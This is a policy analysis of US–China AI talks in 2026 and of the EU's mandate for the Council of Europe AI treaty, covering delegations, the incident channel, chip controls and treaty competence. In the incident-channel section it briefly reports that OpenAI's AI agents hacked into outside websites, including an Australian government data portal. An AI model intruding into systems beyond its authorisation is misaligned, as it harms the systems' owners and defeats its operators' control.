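Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The fullest list of the other officials at the table comes from the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026), which identified them from a broadcast of the meeting. The American side included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Greer, Stephen Miller of the White House and David Perdue, the ambassador to China. Xi brought Foreign Minister Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, who runs the Party leadership's central office. Standart, a Bulgarian newspaper, gives a shorter list of the Americans that is consistent with the Russian one.

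| | Geneva, 14 May 2024 | New York, 20 September 2026 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center | Scott Bessent | Donald Trump |
| Other Americans | Officials from the White House, State and Commerce | Jamieson Greer | Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Greer, Miller and Perdue |
| Chinese lead | Yang Tao | He Lifeng | Xi Jinping |
| Other Chinese | Officials from six state and Party bodies | Not named by Xinhua | Wang Yi, Cai Qi and He Lifeng |
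| Subject | AI risk and safety | Trade, with AI added | The whole relationship, including AI |

The two governments published little about what the leaders agreed on AI. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described the pledge on military AI in more than one way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an operation and an AI system then picked each target without further approval, that would satisfy the second version but break the first.

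Xi's published remarks were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. His remarks are compatible with either of Bessent's versions but don't confirm a specific promise about military operations.

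Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had told other leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Trump will accept limits he sets with Xi but not limits set by a larger group of countries. So far, he has not described any limit that would require an American company to change its practices.

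It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. News reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting but not a working session where officials compared methods for testing models.

### The incident channel and Jay Clayton

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on, and a case from 2026 shows why it might help. OpenAI, an American developer, admitted that its AI agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Chinese officials would have needed to find out quickly whether the American government had ordered an attack.

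Neither government has publicly said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The meaning of "incident" is also uncertain. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The answer affects who should staff each end of the channel, because a treasury official could recognise a market crash but would need help to judge whether a model had escaped its developer's control.

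On 4 October, Trump made an appointment that might have clarified the American side of the talks, naming Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. The other members he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Defense Department's research chief, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). None of them comes from the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI.

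Clayton's published duties are mostly domestic. Trump asked him to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express). By mid-October it was focusing on how to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

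The appointment filled a gap left in March, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as the White House's AI adviser. The Asia Society had hoped for a successor who could bring agencies together and liaise with industry and foreign governments. Clayton has more authority than Sacks had, because he oversees the intelligence agencies. But he is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), so he does not add to the government's ability to test models.

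Clayton also doesn't appear to have taken over any of the diplomacy. Argumenty i Fakty did not list him at the table in Shenzhen, and Bessent was still the lead American official on relations with China the day after, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Clayton's agencies could judge whether a Chinese alert is credible, but neither he nor Trump has said they will.

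### Chips and company executives

China's strongest complaint about American AI policy is about export controls on chips, and both American administrations seem to have kept this issue separate from their talks on AI safety. Singer writes that in 2024 the United States rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. In September 2026, Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

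The timing of new restrictions made AI chips an especially awkward subject in November. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news report republished by HeadTopics, says that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. This does not prove that the governments formally excluded the subject, since the leaders may have discussed it after the cameras left. Xi said that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once and avoid escalation.

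Bessent's team had considerable authority over chips. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint. The American officials offering China cooperation on AI safety were therefore also restricting its access to chips. They could have offered to soften the rule in return for concessions on safety, but there is no public sign that they did.

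This is reasonable evidence of an American red line against trading chips for AI safety, since it seems to have lasted through a change of party and of lead ministry. However, China may never have proposed such a bargain in 2026. The red line also doesn't imply a fixed policy on chip sales, which could change a great deal while the United States still refused to link them to AI safety. Trump's government licensed sales to China of the H200, a less advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, and on 20 November he said he wanted China to get only "older chips".

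Several company executives attended the leaders' summits. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, went to the Beijing summit in May and the Washington summit in September, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, and Lei Jun of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi were guests at the Beijing banquet, according to WOKV (2026). Neither report describes an executive negotiating.

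Executives can influence a mandate without joining a delegation. In October, Huang and Sacks were both still advising Trump on AI, according to The Korea Times. WGCU reports that Huang and Lutnick wanted the United States to sell chips to China, while Bessent took a harder view. In November, Huang resigned from Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a woman suspected of being a Chinese agent, and the government tightened the chip rules. The timing does not establish that Huang's access to Trump had been holding the restrictions back, because Bessent had his own reasons to want them and the scandal also weakened Lutnick, Bessent's opponent in the cabinet.

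The companies that build and test frontier models have the most relevant knowledge for the dialogue, and having a chip maker's executive at a banquet provides little of it. Singer thinks the American government should work closely with the model developers, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or security information when they compare testing methods with China. He warns that officials should also remember that these companies have their own interests.

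### The expertise–authority gap

The Asia Society uses the term "expertise–authority gap" for a problem it finds in both countries. The people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with the power to decide what happens to those models. A delegation made up only of testing experts could discuss testing well but couldn't promise anything. If it included only decision-makers, it could make a promise without knowing whether anyone could carry it out or check it.

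The tables below summarise the Asia Society's account of the main bodies in June 2026.

| American body | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models | Companies cooperate voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release |
| Rest of the Commerce Department | Technical standards and export controls | Its controls are designed for exports, not for safety decisions about releases |
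| National Security Agency | Classified knowledge of AI and cyberattacks, and great influence | As an intelligence agency, it is an awkward choice for early talks with China |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy | It specialises in defending networks, which is only part of the problem |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Practical experience of cyber defence | The same narrow focus on cyber threats |
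| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of models for nuclear risks | A specialised field |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Access to the White House and a large part in promoting AI | Little work on governing frontier models |
| State Department | Experience of arms control and escalation | Arms control may not suit a commercial technology |
| Treasury | Leadership of the China talks and closeness to the president | A small staff with little history in AI |

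| Chinese body | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Registration and security assessment of generative AI services | Its main concerns are online content, data and algorithms |
| Science ministry and industry ministry | Research policy, industrial policy and technical standards | Neither specialises in frontier risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and growing influence over AI | It is not mainly a technical agency |
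| Foreign Ministry | Representation of China in AI talks | It lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other bodies |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | Higher-ranking bodies can step in on sensitive cases |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Knowledge of cyber threats and enforcement powers | Foreign negotiators may rarely see them |
| People's Liberation Army | Knowledge of military uses | It has a separate chain of command |
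| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to leading scientists and institutions, some of which test models | It is a network with no power to negotiate, and does no testing itself |

On the American side, the gap is clearest at CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but they could withdraw. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Trump's order set up a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the most capable models. Security agencies lead the process in coordination with CAISI. This brings the testers closer to people with authority, but developers may still refuse to take part.

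Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to find out whether they could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be among the easiest subjects for early technical talks with China, because neither country wants a third party to acquire such weapons. American officials would find cyberattacks harder to discuss, since they accuse China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing intellectual property.

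The gap in Washington may be narrower than the Asia Society's argument suggests. According to its own briefing, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over fears that adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards. So the department had both CAISI's testers and officials who could restrict access to a particular model. However, Congress had designed that power for a different purpose, and the briefing does not show that CAISI's results led to the decision.

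China has more direct authority. Generative AI services get permission to operate mainly by registering with the Cyberspace Administration, and developers of the underlying models must undergo security assessments. No American agency has an equivalent general power. China has also moved some way towards a common description of extreme risks. In September 2025, a national standards committee and a cybersecurity response centre published the second version of a safety framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over AI.

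China's weakness is the connection between its testers and officials. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. But Chinese testers do not seem to have worked as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI has with American ones, or to have comparable links to security agencies for classified tests. The two governments would also have trouble choosing matching technical delegates, because CAISI is a government body, while the China AI Safety and Development Association brings together universities, laboratories and think tanks. One possible member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

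The 2026 delegations had far more authority than the Geneva ones. He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, the Party's second-highest body, and has allies in the National Development and Reform Commission. Cai Qi is on the Politburo Standing Committee, the highest body, and has a position in the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology policy, was not on the published list for Shenzhen. On the American side, Lutnick's department includes CAISI, but his presence does not mean that its experts influenced what the presidents discussed.

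The Asia Society's theory is that agreements between leaders will produce channels that officials cannot turn into working arrangements. The incident channel fits this theory so far, since neither government had publicly assigned staff to it almost two months after the presidents approved it. But two months is a short time, and governments sometimes keep such arrangements secret. The evidence for the theory would be much stronger if the channel still had no staff after a year, or if an alert arrived and neither side's officials could assess it.

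### Did the lead ministry set the agenda?

The published subjects of the talks give little sign that the Treasury shaped the American agenda. They were testing models before release, reporting incidents and keeping humans in command, rather than subjects that a finance ministry knows and controls. Bessent might have put attacks on banks first, or offered trade concessions in return for commitments on AI. The most specific pledge was about military operations, which the Treasury doesn't run. It also extended the idea behind Biden's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, which was the work of a different administration and party.

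The order of events also suggests that leaders chose the subject. Biden and Xi called for talks on AI risk six months before their officials met in Geneva. In 2026, the New York session came four months after the Beijing summit, and Bessent said in a November speech that he had set up the dialogue at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His remark is weak evidence by itself, because cabinet members routinely credit the president. Chinese officials also describe almost any meeting as guided by the consensus of the two heads of state.

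But officials also shape leaders' agendas. Bessent and He met in New York days before the Washington summit, so they may have drafted much of what the presidents announced. Bessent may also have suggested AI to Trump before the Beijing summit, since he was already running the trade talks and worrying about AI attacks on banks. If so, the Treasury influenced the choice of subject before it had any formal role in AI diplomacy. A dated memo proposing the dialogue would help settle this, but neither government has published one.

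China provides some evidence for the other side of the argument, because its public agenda changed with the lead official even though Xi was in charge both times. In 2024, when the Foreign Ministry led, China complained about American restrictions after a meeting on AI risk. In 2026, He Lifeng's talks covered both AI and trade, and the Commerce Ministry protested about chips separately while Xi spoke about AI safety. A vice-premier responsible for both subjects can pursue chips as a trade issue, so he has less need to raise them in the AI discussion.

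Several other things changed, however. China was dealing with a new American president and may have chosen He because he was Bessent's usual counterpart. According to Singer, it had also invested more in AI safety since Geneva. It was building its own chips too, and Bessent said this was why there were few H200 orders. Any of these changes could have made export controls less prominent in China's AI talks. The Chinese case is consistent with the ministry affecting how a government divides up its demands, but cannot prove it.

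A ministry's remit is a poor guide to how firm its position will be. In Trump's cabinet, the Treasury secretary pressed for tighter limits on chips and the commerce secretary wanted to sell them, although a finance ministry might be expected to favour trade and a department that enforces export controls to favour restrictions. Their disagreement reflects personal views, pressure from industry or both.

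The trade channel's clearest advantage may be that its negotiators meet often. They had already held seven rounds of talks before adding AI, while the officials in charge of the AI channel never managed a lasting series of talks after Geneva. Both countries also have strong economic reasons to continue the trade talks, with a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Negotiators can therefore discuss AI regularly, but disputes unrelated to safety could disrupt their work. If the truce collapses, the officials who are supposed to build the incident channel may stop meeting.

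## The European Union's mandate for the Council of Europe treaty

The European Union has left a much fuller record of its negotiating mandate on AI than the United States or China have. Outsiders can read the European Commission's request for permission to negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI, two rival drafts of the mandate, the decision that ministers adopted, and the Commission's written protest against parts of that decision. Several participants later told an interviewer how the EU behaved in the talks.

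### The Council of Europe and its AI committee

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that ten states founded in 1949. It now has 46 members, including all 27 EU states, but it isn't part of the EU. It is easy to confuse with the Council of the European Union, or EU Council, where ministers from the 27 governments adopt laws and approve the EU's treaties. Countries on other continents often join Council of Europe treaties, such as the 2001 convention on cybercrime, so its AI treaty could become a standard well beyond Europe.

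In September 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a temporary committee to study a legal framework for AI. The temporary committee's feasibility study recommended a new binding treaty in December 2020, according to Hoxtell's study for the Global Public Policy Institute, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). A year later, the temporary committee proposed banning AI uses with "unacceptable" risks and drew attention to mass surveillance and social scoring, according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

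A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 and first met that April. On 30 June, the Committee of Ministers told it to quickly draft a binding treaty open to non-member countries. The AI committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, then circulated a first text, known as the zero draft.

Only the 46 member states could vote in the committee. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists the EU among the other participants, along with observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan. Eleven non-member states took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee published a revised draft in February 2023 and a consolidated draft in July. It finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

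The negotiations produced the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries that ratify it must assess the risks of AI systems, ensure that the systems do not violate existing human rights, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country chooses how to deal with other companies, a compromise that followed a long dispute between the EU and the United States.

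### Article 218

The EU makes treaties under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission, the EU's executive, first recommends negotiations to the EU Council, which can then authorise them and name the negotiator. The EU Council can also issue negotiating directives, which are written aims for the negotiator, and appoint a special committee of national officials whom the negotiator must consult. Once a text exists, the EU Council takes two more decisions, one to sign the treaty and one to conclude it, the EU's term for ratifying it.

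The EU Council usually takes these decisions by qualified majority, so a single government cannot veto a mandate. The European Parliament must be informed at every stage but does not vote on the mandate. Because this treaty concerns a field where Parliament helps make the law, Parliament must consent before the EU Council can conclude it. Like the British Parliament, it can reject the finished text but cannot amend it.

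Who negotiates depends on competence, the legal power to act on a subject. If the EU has exclusive competence, its member states can't make the treaty by themselves, and the Commission normally speaks for all of them. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU exclusive competence when an international agreement might affect common EU rules or alter their scope. If competence is shared, member states can negotiate alongside the Commission. National security is in neither category, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. Most of the arguments over the AI mandate were about which category each part of the new treaty fell into, because that would decide who could negotiate it.

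### Two drafts of the mandate

On 18 August 2022, the Commission asked for permission to negotiate. It claimed exclusive competence, and with it the right to speak for all 27 member governments, because the new treaty would overlap heavily with existing EU law and with the AI Act, a law to regulate AI across the EU that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The AI Act had not passed and the member governments were still rewriting it, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that foreseeable changes in EU law also count when deciding whether the EU has exclusive competence.

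National officials discussed the request on 8 and 13 September in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, which was also working on the AI Act. Czechia, which then held the EU Council's rotating presidency, collected written comments. On 7 October it circulated two compromise versions, Options A and B, in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

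Both options restricted the Commission more than it had wanted. They authorised it to negotiate only on matters of exclusive EU competence and named the telecommunications working party as the committee it had to consult. Both sets of draft directives required the Commission to meet the working party before each negotiating session and report to it in writing afterwards. National delegations could still speak at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, but only in support of the EU's position.

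The options differed on national security. The zero draft covered it, although it excluded national defence. Option A included a recital (an introductory clause that explains a decision) leaving national security to each member state, but it contained no request for the Commission to keep the subject out of the treaty. Member states could have negotiated that part themselves, so Option A also contained a clause on shared competence.

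Under Option B, the Commission would have sought a treaty with the same scope as the AI Act. The presidency explained that the treaty should then exclude national security, because the AI Act would not cover it. This left less reason to mention shared competence, and member states' only stated role was to support the Commission. Option B would probably have given the Commission more control over the talks than Option A, which kept a larger role for governments.

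### Which wording won

Telecommunications officials in the working party made the substantive choices and agreed on a final version on 27 October. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels then received it with a suggestion that ministers adopt it without debate, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Ministers did so on 21 November, just over three months after the Commission's request. The decision bears the name of Zdeněk Nekula, the Czech agriculture minister, who was presiding that day.

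The table compares the two options with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), the mandate that ministers adopted.

| | Option A | Option B | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | A recital leaves it to each member state alone | No such recital | Almost the same recital as Option A |
| Scope of the treaty | Consistent with the AI Act, with no mention of scope | Consistent with the AI Act "including as regards the scope", so without national security | Left to the directives, in a separate addendum |
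| Shared competence | The Commission and member states cooperate closely where each has part of the competence | Member states support the Commission | Same clause as Option A |

Option A clearly won on the recital and on shared competence. The main text of the decision does not settle the dispute over scope, because the EU Council put the directives in an addendum. A Commission representative interviewed by Hoxtell recalled that the EU Council never gave the Commission a mandate to include national security. The lack of a mandate fits Option B's wording, but it would also follow from Option A's recital, since the Commission cannot negotiate on a subject that belongs to the member states alone.

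The Commission welcomed the mandate but objected to four parts of it, in a statement that the Council of the European Union circulated on 16 November. It considered naming a legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its internal market, legally incorrect before anyone knew what the treaty would contain. It also considered limiting the talks to exclusive competence incorrect, because the negotiations might reach other subjects on which the EU could act. The Commission wanted the EU Council to revise the negotiating directives only if the Commission proposed it. It disputed the need for the clause on shared competence because, judging from the zero draft, the entire treaty might fall within the EU's competence.

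The second and fourth objections could both hold if the text might change during the talks. If the whole treaty was a matter of exclusive competence, the limit that the Commission complained about would have no effect unless the text changed, and a negotiator would not want to lose its authority halfway through. The Commission ended by reserving all its rights and promising to negotiate in line with the principles it had just set out. The EU therefore entered the talks with a published mandate whose meaning was openly disputed.

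### Directives tied to an unfinished law

The October draft contained 30 directives. Most were aims, such as an open negotiation process, effective supervision of AI and a treaty that the EU could join. Under two of them, the Commission was to seek a treaty compatible or consistent with the AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process". Changes that EU lawmakers made to the AI Act could therefore also change what the Commission was supposed to seek in Strasbourg.

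Under other directives, the Commission had to seek features of the AI Act, by name or in substance. The treaty was to follow a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous systems, and apply to both public and private bodies. It was also to allow regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, and take account of small businesses. The Commission also had to seek a disconnection clause, which lets EU states apply EU law instead of the treaty in their dealings with each other. Hoxtell finds that several of the AI Act's ideas reached the final text, including the risk-based approach and the sandboxes.

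The directives set aims but did not specify which concessions would require the Commission to leave the talks. In practice, the need for consistency with the AI Act gave the Commission a strong reason to resist a treaty stricter than the Act and a much weaker reason to resist a looser one. A stricter treaty would have forced the EU to rewrite its new law. A looser one would have caused no conflict as long as it let countries adopt stricter rules, which another directive called for.

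The EU's behaviour mostly fits this reading. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. Officials knew that European companies would face the AI Act whatever the treaty contained. One exception is that the Commission fought for the treaty to cover private companies by default, although it eventually gave way.

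In an opinion of 13 October 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the treaty talks an important opportunity to complement the AI Act by strengthening the rights of people affected by AI, according to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. A mandate based on that opinion would have asked the Commission to seek rights that the AI Act lacked. The adopted decision acknowledged that the treaty might set high international standards, but stressed that international rules should remain consistent with EU law.

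### How the Commission slowed the talks

The Council of Europe's committee met in September 2022 while the EU was still discussing its mandate. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate, and that serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. He interviewed seven people in 2025 and cites four of them on the delay: a Commission representative, a civil society representative, a government participant and a member of the committee's leadership. The Commission representative's account is especially valuable because officials have little reason to falsely claim that their own institution delayed a treaty.

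The Commission also had a legal reason for delay. It could not negotiate for the EU without a mandate, and if the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, the member states could not properly negotiate for themselves either. Those states held 27 of the committee's 46 votes, so the committee could hardly agree on much while they waited for instructions.

*The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gave a more critical account at the time. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote it while campaigning against the committee's decision to move the drafting behind closed doors. They wrote that in late 2022 the Commission told its delegates to slow the work until the AI Act was complete, which would have taken much longer than waiting for a mandate.

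The dates fit Hoxtell's version better. The committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023, almost a year before the AI Act became law. But the EU did have to wait for its own legislation on some points. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, during the committee's final session of 11 to 14 March. Each process had its own deadlines, so the close timing does not prove that anyone coordinated them.

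The delay does not seem to have pushed the treaty far off schedule. The committee originally had until 15 November 2023 to draft the text and until the end of 2024 to finalise it, and it finished in March 2024. The EU's slow start mainly left less time for negotiations, and other delegations resented it, according to Hoxtell.

### The dispute over national security

American officials argued that the treaty should cover AI that governments use for national security, while the EU wanted an exemption.

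Hoxtell's interviewees gave two reasons for the American position. Any country could ask to join the treaty, so a duty covering national security would keep out governments such as China's unless they accepted limits on some of their most sensitive uses of AI. The United States also hoped the treaty would shape international norms. If democracies exempted their own security services, they would find it harder to criticise other governments for using the same excuse.

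The EU's position was unsettled at first. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes but did not explicitly exempt national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and the final law excluded military, defence and national security uses. Once this was clear, the Commission insisted that the Council of Europe treaty follow the same approach.

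The United States eventually accepted that the EU and several other countries would not change their position. Article 3 of the treaty exempts activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that governments conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. Civil society groups had wanted much stricter limits, and DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe’s AI Convention negotiators* opposed any blanket exemption for national security and defence. According to Hoxtell, the campaigners influenced the wording of the condition attached to the exemption. A government can still claim to meet that condition without showing anyone what its security services do.

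The EU's constraint was unusually easy for other countries to verify. Article 4(2) is public, and the EU can change it only if all 27 member states agree, so an American negotiator could not dismiss it as an excuse about domestic politics. The outcome fits Schelling's conjecture, since the side that visibly could not concede got the text it wanted.

The law still allowed an agreement on national security. Article 4(2) prevents the EU from taking over the subject, but member states can accept treaty duties on it. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, and Option A's clause on shared competence would have let them negotiate that part of the treaty alongside the Commission, but they chose not to. The member governments could therefore have agreed to the American proposal, which the Commission could not have done by itself, but they did not want to.

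The EU probably took a hardline position in favor of weaker rules, but this is unproven because no published directive told the Commission to refuse the treaty if it covered national security. The American position is even less certain. Hoxtell's main sources on it were a government participant from an unnamed country and a civil society representative who probably would not have seen American instructions. The United States conceded on national security and the EU on private companies, which looks like a trade, but Hoxtell does not report an explicit bargain.

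The EU Council later put a clearer limit in writing. When it authorised signature in August 2024, it stated in a recital of its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) that the Commission should refrain from "discussing or taking any position" on national security in the body that will oversee the treaty. The negotiators had already won the exemption, but the governments still did not want the Commission to reopen the subject.

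### Did economic ministries displace human rights experts?

The Verfassungsblog article also argued that, because the Commission had linked the treaty to the AI Act, many delegates were now officials with an economic portfolio who had handled their countries' positions on that law. In the past, it said, human rights experts would have been expected. If so, the choice of ministry might explain why the EU cared so much about consistency with its own market rules.

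The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the committee's final session allows a rough test of the claim. The table groups the EU states by the employer of each state's first-listed delegate. Ambassadors to the Council of Europe count as foreign ministry staff. Anyone from an economy, finance or enterprise ministry counts as economic, whatever their speciality, which favours the claim. If another ministry covers several subjects, the delegate's department determines the category.

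| Employer of the first-named delegate | Number | EU states |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | 6 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Portugal |
| Foreign ministry | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Digital ministry, department or agency | 5 | Latvia, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |
| Court, university or regulator | 3 | Belgium, Slovenia, Spain |
| Economy or finance ministry | 2 | Ireland, Sweden |
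| Public network body | 2 | Croatia, Italy |
| Interior ministry | 1 | Netherlands |
| Defence ministry | 1 | Cyprus |
| Nobody present | 1 | Luxembourg |

Economic ministries had not taken over the national delegations by the final session. They supplied only 2 of the 26 first-named delegates, and one of those, Sweden's, worked on digital government. Justice and foreign ministries supplied 12. Counting the digital officials and the two network bodies as part of the economic group raises its total to 9, or about 35 percent.

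The article's complaint about missing human rights experts is better supported. Only the Lithuanian delegate's entry mentions human rights. Denmark's justice official worked on data protection, and Bulgaria's diplomat was an ambassador for sustainable development and climate. Some states had human rights specialists further down the list. Czechia brought a lawyer from the office that represents it before the European Court of Human Rights, and Finland and France brought foreign ministry lawyers who worked on human rights.

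The count has serious limits. The first person on the list may not have led the delegation, and a ministry's name reveals little about an official's earlier work. Germany's justice ministry, for example, shared responsibility for the AI Act with its economy ministry, so a justice official could have been the sort of delegate criticized in the article. The list also dates from March 2024, 14 months after the article. Proving that anyone displaced human rights experts would require comparing it with lists from the earlier committee and from 2022.

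The Commission negotiated for the EU, so its own team probably mattered more than the national delegations. The list has ten entries for the Commission: five from its digital department, which had drafted the AI Act, two from the justice department, two from the legal service, and one with no department listed. Two of the five digital department entries seem to be the same person under different spellings. The national officials who supervised the Commission came from the telecommunications working party. The people responsible for the AI Act could therefore shape the EU's position from Brussels without replacing anyone in the national delegations in Strasbourg.

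### Signature and ratification

The EU signed the treaty in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, eight days after the EU Council authorised it. By then the dispute about competence was over. The EU Council accepted that the EU had exclusive competence to sign and concluded that only the EU, not its 27 member states, should become a party. The Commission had argued in November 2022 that the whole treaty might fall within the EU's exclusive competence. Since then, the AI Act had become law, and the treaty's exemption for national security had removed the clearest objection to that argument.

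If the EU joins the treaty alone, it might have only one vote in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will interpret the treaty and consider amendments. The EU Council therefore wants 27 votes for the EU, which the Commission would cast after coordinating with the member states. Each state can also send one representative as part of the EU delegation. If other countries refuse to give the EU 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the treaty as well.

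Approval within the EU was slow but caused little open conflict. On 3 June 2025, the Commission proposed concluding the treaty, and national officials asked for no changes to the text (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, 2025). The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 (AlgeriaTech, *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It*) by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

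Ratification changes little for companies in the EU. The draft decision on conclusion, which EU Monitor reproduces, provides that the EU will implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The EU also formally declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The EU thus achieved a central aim of the 2022 mandate, which was to avoid having to rewrite its law to fit the treaty.

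The treaty was still not in force in mid-2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the Dutch government's treaty database listed only the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). According to a later version of that page, twenty countries had signed in addition to the EU by 15 June, when Albania signed. Fifteen of the twenty are Council of Europe members.

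The EU's decision to join alone makes it harder for the treaty to enter into force. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states could easily have supplied those three, but they are not joining separately, so the three must come from the other 19 members, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. The EU plans to let its member states join if it doesn't get 27 votes, but this is unlikely to help, because the countries that join will settle the voting rules only after the treaty enters into force.

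## The United States' position in the Council of Europe treaty talks

As an observer state, the United States could propose wording and join the drafting but could not vote, while the EU's member states held more than half of the votes. The EU won the argument over national security but lost most of the argument over private companies to the United States, whose negotiators drew their power from their threat not to sign.

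### Opt-in and opt-out

The committee's zero draft of June 2022 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) compared the committee's published drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The zero draft regulated companies directly, as "AI providers" and "AI users", and gave "AI subjects" rights such as human review of a decision. The committee had dropped these terms and most of the related rights by the consolidated draft of July 2023.

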